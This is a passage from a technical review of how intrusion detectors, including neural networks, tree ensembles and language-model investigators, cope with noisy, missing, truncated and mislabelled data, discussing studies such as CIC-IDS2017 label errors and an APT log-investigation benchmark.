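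| Standard deviation of the noise | Weighted F1, without gate | Weighted F1, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.002 | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 0.005 | 90.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.01 | 77.3% | 85.9% |

If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as the description suggests, noise of 0.01 is only 1% of the range. It still lowered the ungated model's weighted F1 by more than 20 points and the gated model's by 13, although the paper's title calls the design "noise-immune". The loss of detections could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. About 70% of the records are normal, which helps keep weighted F1 high, but confusing one type of attack with another lowers it. The paper reports no detection rate under noise and tests no tree ensemble.

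The gate's advantage is also uncertain. BGA's scores on the clean version of this dataset range from 93.0% to 98.9% across the paper's experiments, and the paper doesn't report how much the noise results vary between training runs. The 8.6-point gap at the highest noise level is larger than that 5.9-point range, but the experiment needs repeating.

These results seem to conflict with Zaro's, in which neural networks lost little to random changes many times larger. The results for tree ensembles differ just as much: Zaro's were almost unaffected, while LightGBM lost nearly half of its detections on CIC-IDS2017. The size of the noise relative to the evidence therefore explains the difference better than the type of model does. A flood of traffic still looks like a flood when its packet count is badly wrong. In the pipeline data, however, some attacks tamper with control settings, and *BGA*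 mentions deviations of less than 1% among the signs that its model has to recognise. Noise of 1% can hide such a sign from any detector that has no other evidence.

### Changed wording and parsing errors in logs

System logs are text, so their noise takes a different form. Many log detectors first use a parser, which separates the constant part of each message from the variable part. *Tools and Benchmarks for Automated Log Parsing* (2018), which compares 13 parsers on 16 sets of logs, warns that an inaccurate parser can greatly limit the steps that follow.

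A parser should turn "Login accepted for alice" and "Login accepted for bob" into the same template, "Login accepted for *". If it mistakes the names for constant text, it creates a separate template for each user, and a familiar event looks new. If it mistakes "accepted" for a variable, successful and failed logins both become "Login * for *". A model that receives only the templates then cannot tell a hundred failed password guesses from a hundred ordinary logins.

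*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) measured how this second kind of error affects detection. It compared two versions of each set of parsed logs, made as similar as possible except that one kept normal and abnormal logs distinct while the other made some of them identical. Detection was significantly worse with the second version for every technique and dataset, including neural networks and two other kinds of classifier, support vector machines and random forests. On logs from Hadoop, a system for processing data on many computers, F1 fell by up to 90 percentage points.

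The 90-point figure is a worst case. The researchers didn't control how many logs became indistinguishable, so their results don't show how much harm a parser with, say, a 1% error rate would do.

A small error rate can affect many predictions when a model reads sequences. Suppose a detector like DeepLog predicts each message from the previous ten. One wrong template then affects 11 predictions, the one checked against it and the next ten, which use it as input. If 1% of templates are wrong at random, about 10% of predictions involve at least one error. Real errors are unlikely to be random, because a parser that misreads a message will probably misread it every time it appears.

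Rewording a message can also cause false alarms. If an update replaces "Login accepted" with "Sign-in approved", a model that identifies messages only by number has no number for the new one and may raise an alarm at every login. Cannady's numbering of payloads had the same weakness. Some newer detectors instead represent each message by the meaning of its words, so "accepted" and "approved" produce similar inputs.

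*Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021) tested LogRobust, a neural network that uses word meanings, and a support vector machine on logs from two supercomputers, using several parsers. The researchers then corrected the parsing errors in one of the datasets by hand and ran both detectors again. The choice of parser and the accuracy of parsing affected the results. Existing methods also lost the meaning of words missing from their vocabulary, a serious limitation when an update introduces new terms. The researchers propose detecting anomalies without a parser.

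Transformers have the same difficulty if they depend on parsed logs. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) warns that a parsing error can give messages about the same event different embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model). To reduce such errors, the researchers wrote extra patterns for each dataset to help the parser recognise the variable parts of each message. The detector's tolerance therefore depended partly on handwritten rules, which someone would have to keep up to date.

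Most of the anomalies in these supercomputer and Hadoop logs are faults rather than intrusions. Parsing errors would damage the evidence of an intrusion in the same way, but the loss could be much larger or smaller.

### A fair test of tolerance

A convincing test would add noise to the traffic rather than to the finished features. *ZT-SDN* (2024) did this by training an anomaly detector on a 55-megabit link with no noticeable delay, then running it on a link of less than 20 megabits while gradually adding delay and jitter. The lower bandwidth alone caused no errors. At very high delays, the detector handled UDP better than TCP, plausibly because a TCP sender waits for acknowledgements, so a delay also changes when it sends later packets. Adding noise to a finished flow record would not reproduce this effect.

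To test Cannady's claim, researchers could run the same attacks and harmless sessions over a clean link and over links with increasing delay, jitter and clock error. They would calculate the features from the packets the monitor recorded, to preserve correlations between errors. A neural network, a tree ensemble and a set of handwritten rules would all receive the same features. Researchers would need to train separate versions of the network and the ensemble on clean and noisy traffic, holding out whole attack campaigns for testing.

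Each detector's threshold should be set on clean harmless traffic and then kept fixed, and the results should include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at every noise level. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes "robustness curves" to analyse how neural networks respond to noise, and a similar curve for each detector would make the detectors easy to compare. Repeating the test with the usual laboratory method, which adds independent noise of the same size to each feature, would show how much that method overstates a detector's tolerance of noise.

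If the neural network trained on clean traffic lost fewer detections than the tree ensemble and the rules, without raising more false alarms, Cannady would have been right about neural networks in particular. If all the detectors declined at about the same rate, the tolerance would come from the features. If only the versions trained on noisy traffic still performed well, designers would have to build in tolerance through training, and it would probably extend only to the kinds of noise they included.

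## Does a detector cope with missing data?

Cannady's 1998 claim covered both incomplete and distorted data, but the experiment tested neither. A detector can still use a noisy value, even though the value is wrong. When data are missing, somebody has to decide what the detector receives instead, and people often don't notice the gap.

| What is missing | Example | What the detector receives |
|---|---|---|
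| A value | The monitor failed to record a flow's duration | A blank |
| The end of a flow | The detector has to decide after five packets | What looks like a short flow |
| Some packets | A router samples one packet in 100 | A flow with counts that are too low |
| Some log events | An overloaded audit system drops messages | A sequence that skips steps |
| A whole log source | A computer has no monitoring software | Nothing |

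Only the blank is obviously incomplete. In the other four cases, the data can look like ordinary activity, so a detector may give a confident score based on very little evidence.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

*Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, lists packet loss, incomplete collection, preprocessing errors and unavailable attributes as causes of missing values. The cause determines whether the remaining data are representative.

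Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the contents of the records. A faulty cable that loses one record in 100, whatever the record contains, leaves a smaller but representative sample. The similar term "missing at random" means the chance of a gap depends only on things the monitor did record. For example, a monitor might often fail to record the duration of UDP flows but always record the protocol. A designer can then estimate a missing duration from the recorded durations of other UDP flows.

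The hardest case is data "missing not at random", where the chance of a gap depends on the missing information itself. An intruder who deletes log entries removes the ones that record the intrusion. A flood of traffic can have a similar effect by overloading the monitor, so that the losses are concentrated in the attack traffic.

Some attacks also leave little to record. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks that reached their victims through trusted channels such as shared software packages, then searched the victims' logs for traces of 47 attack steps. They found at least one trace of each of the 31 steps in which the attacker got in, ran code, kept access, avoided defences, contacted a controller or sent data out. They found traces of only 6 of the 16 steps in which the attacker explored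 the machine, collected files or looked for passwords. Nine of the ten invisible steps ran entirely in memory, and encryption hid the other. The monitors were working properly, so repairing them would not have filled these gaps.

### Filling in a blank

The value a designer substitutes for a missing one can determine whether the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a feature measures mean packet size, which in the training data has an average of 600 bytes and a standard deviation of 200. The designer standardises it by subtracting 600 and dividing by 200, and the neuron weights the result by 0.5. An attack flow has a true value of 1,000 bytes, and its other features and the bias together contribute 0.4 to the neuron's sum.

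| Value used | Standardised value | Contribution | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes (true value) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 600 bytes (the mean) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0 bytes | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

Filling the blank with zero before standardising lowers the total by 1.5, as if the monitor had measured an extremely small packet size. This would hide the attack at a threshold of 0.5. If the weight were −0.5, the same mistake would raise the total by 1.5 and could set off false alarms. The mistake is easy to make because a zero filled in after standardising is harmless, since it then stands for the mean.

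Replacing a missing value with the mean doesn't shift the total, but it discards the evidence that value would have provided. The attack's unusual packet size would have added 1.0, and without it the flow no longer triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.7. A neural network has no special protection against this and can make up for the lost evidence only if its other inputs contain some of the same information.

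A better method is to estimate the missing value from the rest of the record. Sometimes the estimate is exact, as when the monitor has lost a flow's duration but kept its packet count and packet rate. More often it is approximate. If packet size has a correlation of 0.8 with another feature, and that feature is 2 standard deviations above its mean, the usual linear estimate of packet size is 1.6 standard deviations above its mean, or 920 bytes. The score is then 0.77, close to the true 0.80.

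*Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* describes a more elaborate version that uses generative adversarial networks. These are pairs of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. A trained pair can fill a gap with a value that fits the surrounding data, but that value may be wrong. If nearly all the training traffic was harmless, the most plausible value will usually be a harmless one, so filling a gap in an attack record may make the record look normal.

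### Missingness flags and hidden inputs

Filling a blank also hides that it was blank. A designer can keep this information by adding a missingness flag, an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. The neuron learns a weight for the flag as it does for any other input. If that weight is 0.7 in the example above, filling with the mean and setting the flag has the same effect as filling with 880 bytes. For a single neuron, then, the flag lets training choose the best number to fill in. A network with several layers can also, for example, rely more on packet counts when packet size is missing.

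The flag can also help distinguish attacks from harmless traffic. Suppose 1% of flows are attacks, and a value is missing from 30% of attack flows but only 3% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a flow with a missing value has a 9% chance of being an attack. If the value were missing completely at random, the chance would stay at 1%.

But the flag is useful only while the cause of the gaps stays the same. If a sensor failed on the day researchers recorded the attacks, the flag would separate attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly in their dataset but would not help elsewhere. Arp and colleagues warned about this kind of shortcut.

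A designer can also prepare a neural network for missing data by hiding some of its inputs at random during training. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the target output is 1 when both are 1. A neuron could give one input a weight of 1 and ignore the other, or give each a weight of 0.5. Both solutions give the correct output on complete data. If training hides each input 20% of the time by setting it to 0, the average squared error on examples where both inputs are 1 is 0.20 with a single input and 0.12 with both. Training therefore favours the solution that uses both inputs.

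This works only if another input contains the same evidence and is still available. If one fault removes both inputs 20% of the time, the average error is 0.20 for either solution. A designer who expects to lose a whole log source should hide whole sources during training, because hiding single values won't prepare the network for that.

Tree ensembles, like neural networks, can adapt to missing values. XGBoost, for instance, learns which branch a record should take when the value tested at a split is missing.

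### An industrial study with 40% of values missing

In one experiment, missing data seems to have done no harm. Duque Anton, Sinha and Schotten (2019), in *Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Data with SVM and Random Forests*, used four days of simulated traffic from a gas pipeline's control system. About 22% of the 274,627 packets were attacks. Each packet had features such as the pipeline's pressure, the target pressure and whether the pump was on, but 40% of the values were missing.

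The researchers filled the gaps by interpolating over time, separately for each feature. For example, if the pressure was 10.0 and then 10.4 four seconds later, the estimate for one second after the first reading is 10.1. A random forest then classified 99.8% of packets correctly, and a support vector machine 92.5%. They report that interpolation didn't reduce the accuracy of any model they tested.

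Interpolation is reasonable here because pipeline pressure changes slowly compared with the time between readings, so a missing value very likely lies between its neighbours. It works less well for a pump, which is either on or off. Interpolating between off (0) and on (1) can give 0.5, which isn't a real state. This may have mattered little in the experiment, because the random forest relied on pressure more than on any other feature and hardly used the pump's state.

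The study is weaker evidence than the 40% figure suggests. Duque Anton and colleagues report no comparison of different ways to fill the gaps, so the size of any loss is unknown. They describe the values as missing completely at random, but they also explain that Modbus, the system's communication protocol, transfers only the values a device has requested. The gaps therefore depend on what the devices were doing. An attacker who sends unusual commands could change the pattern of gaps, and interpolation would hide that change unless the designer flagged the missing values.

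Interpolation also uses the next reading, which a real-time detector wouldn't have yet. The detector would have to wait for it or repeat the last known value, and repeating is least accurate when something has just changed.

The experiment didn't include a neural network. Interpolation happens before the data reaches the model, so a neural network would receive the same good estimates, but the study doesn't show how well it would use them. Interpolation is also hard to apply to flow records, because consecutive flows may come from different people using different programs. There is little reason to expect a missing packet size to lie between those of its neighbours.

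### Flows cut short

A flow record is complete only when the conversation has ended, which may be too late to stop an attack. A detector meant to block traffic therefore has to judge a flow from its first few packets. Monitors also cut long flows into pieces. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, first processed their data with a limit of 120 seconds per record. One long attack using Heartbleed, a flaw that lets an attacker read a server's memory, became 11 records.

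For their main experiment, they rebuilt the flows from one day of CIC-IDS2017, which contained harmless traffic and attempts to make a web server unavailable. They allowed flows of up to five hours and left out the Heartbleed attack because it had too few examples. They then cut each flow after 2 packets, after 3, and so on up to 20. The totals, averages and timings for a flow cut at 5 packets cover only those 5 packets.

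Pekar and Jozsa trained and tested a random forest on complete flows, and it did well. When they tested the same kind of model on flows that were cut short, precision and recall fell by up to 30%. The model needed about seven or eight packets before it could usefully separate attacks from harmless traffic. When it also had to name the type of attack, its results were unstable wherever the flows were cut.

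Training on cut flows largely solved the problem. When the training flows were cut at the same packet as the test flows, the random forest separated attacks from harmless traffic well with as few as two packets, though slightly less well on the shortest flows. It needed at least six packets to identify the type of attack. The first few packets therefore contained enough evidence to detect most of these attacks, but a model trained on complete flows had learned to rely on other patterns. For example, a decision tree might have learned that attacks in its training data usually have more than six packets. It would then classify every flow cut at five packets as harmless, whatever those packets contained.

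These results are hard to compare because each test includes only flows with at least as many packets as the cutoff. For example, the test at seven packets excludes flows of six.

| Flows | Attack flows | Harmless flows | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 175,987 | 326,363 | 35% |
| Cut at 2 packets | 175,985 | 324,508 | 35% |
| Cut at 3 packets | 170,916 | 119,229 | 59% |
| Cut at 7 packets | 168,716 | 91,375 | 65% |
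| Cut at 10 packets | 56,718 | 84,555 | 40% |
| Cut at 17 packets | 2,458 | 58,779 | 4% |

As the number of packets rises from 2 to 7, the test loses almost three-quarters of its harmless flows but only 4% of its attack flows. Some of the improvement at seven packets may therefore come from losing short harmless flows rather than from the extra information in each record. The changing share of attacks also affects precision. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99% if 65% of the flows are attacks, but only 80% if 4% are.

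The overall figures also hide large differences between attacks. About 83% of the flows from Slowhttptest, a tool that ties up a server with very slow requests, ended before their seventh packet. A detector that waited for seven packets would never score these flows unless it also scored flows that ended sooner. Waiting for the seventh packet also delays scoring, by an average of 0.7 seconds for the fastest of the four attack tools and 8.6 seconds for Slowhttptest.

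Pekar and Jozsa also tried cutting flows after a fixed time, from 5 milliseconds to 20 seconds. The results varied more than when they cut flows after a fixed number of packets, perhaps because the same half-second may contain two packets of one flow and dozens of another. They warn that an attacker could evade an early detector by behaving normally for the first few packets. They tested only a random forest, so it remains open whether neural networks would give similar results.

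### Neural networks that read the first packets

Newer neural networks avoid part of the problem by reading packets directly instead of waiting for summary statistics. *A-THENA*, the transformer for smart devices described in the previous section, receives the bytes and arrival times of a flow's first packets. The times matter because a transformer given only the packets' order could not distinguish password-guessing attempts 0.01 seconds apart from harmless packets 2 seconds apart.

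On three datasets of attacks on smart devices, its accuracy was on average 3.7 percentage points higher than that of the best model using flow statistics. It was also 5.1 points higher than that of related early detectors, some of which learn from flows of varying length so that a single model can update its prediction as packets arrive. This is good evidence that a neural network can detect attacks early if its designers build and train it to do so. It doesn't show that a neural network trained on complete flows would handle partial ones better than Pekar and Jozsa's random forest did.

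Results on ordinary traffic show that the number of packets a neural network needs also varies with the task. *FastFlow* (2025) describes a neural network that decides for each flow when it has read enough packets to classify it. On traffic from mobile apps, it read 12.7 packets on average and reached an F1 of 89.2%, averaged equally over the classes. A model that always read 5 packets reached 73.0%, and one that always read 45 reached 89.0%. On a second dataset, the same method read 3.9 packets on average and reached an F1 of 99.3%. The threshold of seven packets is therefore probably specific to one day's traffic and one model.

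### Sampled and lost packets

A flow that is cut short still has its first packets, but sampling removes packets from anywhere in a flow and removes many flows altogether. If a router keeps one packet in 100 at random, a flow of 10 packets has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, while a flow of 1,000 packets is almost certain to appear.

Accidental losses have a similar bias. *Adaptive Load-Aware Sampling for Network Monitoring on Multicore Commodity Hardware* (2016) notes that when an overloaded monitor drops packets at random, short flows tend to disappear and busy connections tend to be overrepresented. The paper proposes keeping the first packets of every connection and dropping later ones when the load is too high. In tests with Snort, a signature-based detector, this avoided random losses and let the detector see every connection. The method still cuts some flows short, but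 a designer can prepare for that by training on partial flows.

Some features, such as packet count, are easy to correct for sampling. If one packet in 100 is sampled, multiplying the count by 100 gives a fair estimate for a long flow, although for a flow of 1,000 packets it would typically be off by about 300. Other features can't be corrected like this. If an attacker probes 1,000 ports with one packet each, the sample would contain about ten probes, which could easily come from a misconfigured program. Multiplying by 100 wouldn't reveal which other ports the attacker tried, or even that there were any.

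*Where to Sample* (Romeiras Amado, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) measured how missing packets affect detection, using 84 recorded attacks from three datasets. It tested Kitsune, the group of autoencoders from the first section, and HyperVision, a detector that doesn't need a separate training phase. Both detectors performed far worse when few packets remained. Their AUC often fell below 0.5, which means that attacks tended to get lower anomaly scores than harmless traffic.

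Detectors on fast links have to sample packets because they are too slow to process them all. The Kitsune paper reports that its detector could process 150 megabits per second. On a link carrying a terabit per second, it could process only about one packet in 6,700, assuming packets are of similar size.

Romeiras Amado and colleagues found that it matters a great deal whether sampling happens before or after the features are computed. Their system, Peregrine, uses a programmable switch, a device that forwards traffic and can perform simple calculations on each packet. The switch updates the features with every packet, then passes only a small sample of the feature records to the detector. In the port-scanning example, a feature that counts the ports an attacker has tried would reach 1,000 before any sampling. The next record to reach the detector would contain that total, whereas sampling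 the packets first would leave a count of about ten.

With this design, detection remained effective even when the detector received only about a thousandth as many records. The switch can do only simple arithmetic, so some features are approximations, but approximate features from all packets worked better than exact features from a sample. The switch also has little memory, so it can track only a limited number of flows at once. Some flows may get no verdict, because a brief flow may end before the switch sends a record of it.

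For a neural network, the main remedy was to prevent data loss. The same change helped HyperVision, so the benefit isn't limited to one type of model.

### Dropped log events

Missing data causes a different problem for detectors that read system logs, because a dropped event changes the apparent order of the others. In a sequence model such as DeepLog, one lost message disturbs about as many predictions as one parsing error. The first message after the gap may look impossible even though the program ran normally.

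A detector that only counts events is much less sensitive to missing data. Ryan and colleagues' 1997 detector used how often each person ran each command in a day, and losing 1% of the commands would hardly change those totals. But the detector would miss an attack that consists of ordinary commands in an unusual order.

Dropped events are more serious if they are part of the attack. Suppose an intruder logs in, creates a new administrator account and then deletes the message about the new account. The remaining events look like an ordinary login followed by ordinary work by an administrator. Hiding random events during training wouldn't help much, because the detector would learn to accept such gaps as harmless.

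### Language models that investigate with fewer logs

The most detailed recent test of missing logs concerns large language models that investigate a suspected break-in, rather than detectors that score single events. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 attacks by skilled groups from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, less than 0.07% of them malicious. They removed records in different ways to produce 370 test cases under seven conditions. The main experiments used ten of the attacks and eleven language models.

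| Condition | Records available | Share of attack actions that the records can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Records from the computers themselves | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Records of traffic between computers | 37.3% |
| Limited retention | The most recent 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Sampling | About half of the groups of related network records, and all records from the computers | 94.7% |
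| Targeted deletion | All except the records that would prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Harmless deletion | All except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% |

A model begins with three leads, one real and two false alarms. It searches the logs and writes a report that cites records as evidence. With all logs available, 70% of the provable actions needed at least two records. For example, one record may show that process 4,012 created a file, and another that process 4,012 was the web server, so the report has to cite both.

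The main measure is citation coverage, the share of provable actions for which the report cites enough evidence. Across all seven conditions, the models found enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models with and without network records on 41 actions that could be proved either way, which gives 451 results per condition. Citation coverage is the share of these results with enough cited evidence. It fell only from 27.5% to 25.9% without the network records, but the reports covered different actions. Of the 124 results with enough cited evidence when the models had all the records, 44 (35.5%) no longer had it when the models had only endpoint logs, although those logs could still prove the actions. The models gained 37 others, so the total fell by only seven.

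Much of this change may be unrelated to missing logs. The models investigated each condition separately, and a language model can take a different path each time it runs. The researchers' confidence intervals don't measure this variation, but the condition that removed only harmless records gives a rough idea of its size. In that condition, 21 of 81 covered results (26%) lost their support even though the evidence was intact.

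The reasons for the losses differed, however. In the endpoint-only condition, which lacked the network records, 32 of the 44 losses occurred because the model never found enough evidence. In the control, which removed harmless records, this explained only 5 of the 21 losses. In the other 16, the model found the evidence but didn't cite it properly. Of the results covered at the start, about 26% were lost in the endpoint-only condition because the model didn't find enough evidence, compared with 6% in the control. The two comparisons don't use exactly the same actions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that missing sources disrupt the search.

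In one investigation, for example, an intruder had used a web server's own program to create a malicious page. The records that proved this were still available when the network records were removed. With all logs available, the model found the proof by searching the affected machine. Without the network records, it searched a web access log that was no longer there and never found the proof, even though it had received a list of the available sources.

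The small drop across the eleven models is an average of very different results. MiniMax-M3 lost 10 of its 19 covered actions and gained none, while GPT-6-Astra, which had the highest coverage, lost only one of 20 and gained five. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs, the software that lets a model search and use tools, and its coverage fell by an average of 25 points without the network records. Tolerance of missing logs therefore seems to depend strongly on the model.

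Language models are neural networks, but unlike the detectors Cannady had in mind, they can choose what to look for next. That should help them work around missing data, and at least for the stronger models, it often did.

### When log sources overlap

Overlapping logs can replace some of the lost evidence, as in the supply-chain attacks described above. Tan and colleagues used fixed rules, not a neural network, to recognise attack steps such as installing a package, downloading more code and sending data out. They then counted how many of the expected steps the rules recovered from different combinations of logs.

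The best single data source for each attack recovered 39% of the steps on average, and all sources together recovered 48%. The right combination mattered more than the number of sources. In one attack through a malicious software package, the system log revealed two of the four expected steps. Adding records from a network monitor revealed a third, but adding three more sources did not reveal the fourth.

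Missing records explain only part of the shortfall. The researchers searched the raw logs by hand for 14 steps that the rules had failed to recover. In 10 cases, the logs contained evidence that the rules didn't recognise, and in the other four the evidence was ambiguous. A learned detector might have recognised some of this evidence, but the researchers didn't test one.

Tan and colleagues then kept a random 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the events from each source and repeated each test five times. Performance fell more slowly with several sources than with one. At 25%, the combined sources kept a larger share of their original performance than single sources did, but at 10% every combination did badly.

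Probability explains both results. Suppose an attack step leaves one record in each of two logs, and either record is enough to reveal it. If each log keeps a random 25% of its events, the chance that at least one record survives is 44%, compared with 25% for a single log. If each log keeps only 10%, the chance is 19%, so most steps leave no surviving record even with two logs.

Having two logs helps only if a record from either one is enough. If an investigator needs both records, the chance of having them is 6% when each log keeps 25% of its events and 1% when each keeps 10%. The sampling condition in Wang and colleagues' test avoids some of this loss by keeping or removing related records together. At a 50% sampling rate, two related records both survive half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each is sampled separately.

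## Can a detector learn from few, mislabelled or contaminated examples?

Faults in the training data can weaken a detector even if every record it later receives is accurate and complete. The data may contain too few attacks, some labels may be wrong, or traffic assumed to be normal may include attacks.

### Too few attacks

With very few examples, training cannot distinguish a trait of the attack from a coincidence. Suppose the training data consists of five attack flows and five harmless ones, described by 80 features that have nothing to do with attacks. The chance that a given feature is higher, or lower, in all five attack flows than in all five harmless ones is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 80 separates the two groups perfectly is 47%. A neural network that relied mostly on that feature would classify the training flows perfectly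 but do no better than guessing on new ones.

With 50 flows of each kind, such a perfect coincidence is practically impossible, but the examples may still lack variety. If all 50 attack flows come from one password-guessing program, the neural network learns that program's traffic patterns.

One remedy is to supply some of the missing knowledge as rules. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines a neural network with rules that software derives from labelled traffic. For each type of attack, the software finds the features that differ most from harmless traffic. It then sets limits based on the harmless values, such as the level that only 0.5% of harmless flows exceed. Each rule combines up to three conditions based on these limits. For example, a rule for a SYN flood, in which an attacker sends many requests to open connections, might require a high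 rate of requests and many uncompleted connections.

The software tests each rule on separate data and gives it one of three roles:

| Role | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Precision of at least 90%, false alarm rate of at most 1.5% | Strong evidence for the attack |
| Helper | Detection rate of at least 35%, false alarm rate of at most 5% | Supports the neural network's prediction |
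| Disqualifier | Precision of at least 90% for a different class, false alarm rate of at most 2% | Blocks the prediction |

The researchers also removed rules by hand if they relied on known quirks of the datasets.

A rule can match partially because a sigmoid function smooths its cut-off, so a flow just below the limit still provides some evidence. The neural network gives a probability for each class, and DeepProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, combines these probabilities with the evidence from the rules.

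Saad and colleagues tried several ways to combine the neural network with the rules. The "anchored" version accepts an attack if no disqualifier matches and either a sufficient rule matches or the neural network and the helper rules both indicate it. Suppose no disqualifier matches, and the attack's probability is 0.4 from the neural network, 0.9 from a sufficient rule and 0.8 from the helper rules. The neural network and the helper rules together give 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that at least one of the two conditions holds is then 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.32), or about 0.93.

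The "guarded" version requires the neural network to agree with at least one sufficient or helper rule. The same evidence then gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.39, which might be too low to raise an alarm.

Training adjusts the neural network through this combined calculation. When the rules already give the right answer, the error is small and the weights hardly change, so the network can use the few examples mostly to learn the cases that the rules miss.

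### What 50 examples can and cannot do

Saad and colleagues tested the packet version of DeepWeave on data from CIC-IDS2018. They gave each model the same number of examples of every attack class, plus an equal total number of harmless packets, and averaged the results over five random draws. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, in which rare attacks count as much as common ones.

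| Detector | 50 examples per attack class | 1,000 | 5,000 | False alarm rate with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.632 | 0.843 | 0.863 | 7.5% |
| Rules alone | 0.725 | 0.834 | 0.857 | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| DeepWeave, guarded | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.8% |
| DeepWeave, anchored | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.1% |

With 50 examples per class, the anchored version did much better than either of its parts. The neural network alone never matched it, and its best score was 0.869, with 10,000 examples per class.

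However, DeepWeave had used more than 50 labelled examples. The software derived the rules once from a larger pool of labelled traffic, which did not benefit the neural network alone or the random forest. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes few current labels but plenty of historical knowledge. That is realistic for a familiar type of attack, but there would be no such pool for a new type.

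The random forest also did well with 50 examples and no rules, so the neural network's poor score doesn't mean that 50 examples contain too little information. With 5,000 examples, the random forest overtook DeepWeave. Another detector in the study, SPHBI, converts each packet's header into a black-and-white image. It reached 0.992 with 1,000 examples, better than any version of DeepWeave with that many.

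The researchers' choice of examples probably helped every model. When they split the data, they kept packets from the same flow together but divided attack campaigns between the training and test sets, so the 50 training packets came from the same attacks as the test packets. An organisation's first 50 examples are more likely to come from a single incident.

The best version of DeepWeave to use is also hard to predict. With 50 examples per class, the macro-F1 ranged from 0.644 to 0.977 depending on how the system combined the rules and the neural network. On flow records from CIC-IDS2017, the guarded version was best, at 0.849, compared with 0.595 for the neural network alone and 0.679 for the random forest. When the models received both packets and flows, the anchored version reached only 0.828 with 5,000 examples per class, while neural networks without rules reached 0.970. An operator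 would need labelled attacks to choose between the versions, but these are scarce.

### Random and systematic labelling errors

The damage from wrong labels depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the training data contain 100 attack flows with identical features, and 20 of them are labelled "harmless". If the model gives these flows a score of s, each correct label pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − s, and each wrong label pushes it down in proportion to s. The two effects balance when 80 × (1 − s) = 20 × s, which gives a score of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still flags all 100 flows.

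Random errors may therefore do little harm if there are many examples and most labels are right. But if all 100 flows have the wrong label, training pushes the score towards 0, and the detector learns to miss the attack. Software tends to produce consistent errors like these because it repeats the same mistake on the same kind of traffic. Ghosh and Schwartzbard's 1999 labels had a similar fault, because they marked a whole session as an attack if one program in it misbehaved.

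### How errors entered CIC-IDS2017

Some of the best-documented errors are in CIC-IDS2017, the dataset used for many of the results in earlier sections. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced them to how the dataset's makers built and labelled the flows.

The makers used the program CICFlowMeter to turn packets into flows. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, a connection normally closes after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to show that it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The packets that followed, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. A leftover from an attack has an attack label, but it records only the end of a connection.

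The leftovers also caused the opposite error. When one timed out, the program sometimes swapped the source and destination of the next flow. The labelling rule depended on the direction of the traffic, so it could then label an attack as harmless.

The rule was very broad and labelled any flow as an attack if it went from an attacker's address to a victim's address while the attack was under way. The makers did not check what each flow contained, and the published times of the attacks were imprecise. As a result, many flows labelled as attacks were failed connections or connections in which the attacker sent no data.

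Engelen and colleagues first rejoined the leftovers to their original flows. They then relabelled attack flows as "attempted" if the attacker sent no data, except for port scans, which do not need to send any.

| Attack | Original flows | After rejoining leftovers | After removing "attempted" flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a file server | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| Distributed denial of service | 128,022 | 95,123 | 95,123 |
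| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |

The botnet and cross-site scripting counts rose at first, partly because the repair recovered attack flows with harmless labels.

After the leftovers were rejoined, only about 9,100 of the 443,000 attack flows (2%) counted as "attempted". But these included 67% of the botnet flows, 89% of the password guessing on the website and 96% of the cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. A low overall error rate can therefore hide classes in which most labels are doubtful.

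A random forest trained on these labels recognised botnet traffic partly by RST packets, which abort a connection, so it had learned to identify failed connections rather than a working botnet. When Engelen and colleagues relabelled the failed connections and retrained the model, its detection rate for botnet flows rose from 45% to 99%, while the weighted F1 stayed at 0.99. They reported results only for the random forest, but the same shortcut would also reduce the training error of a neural network trained on those labels.

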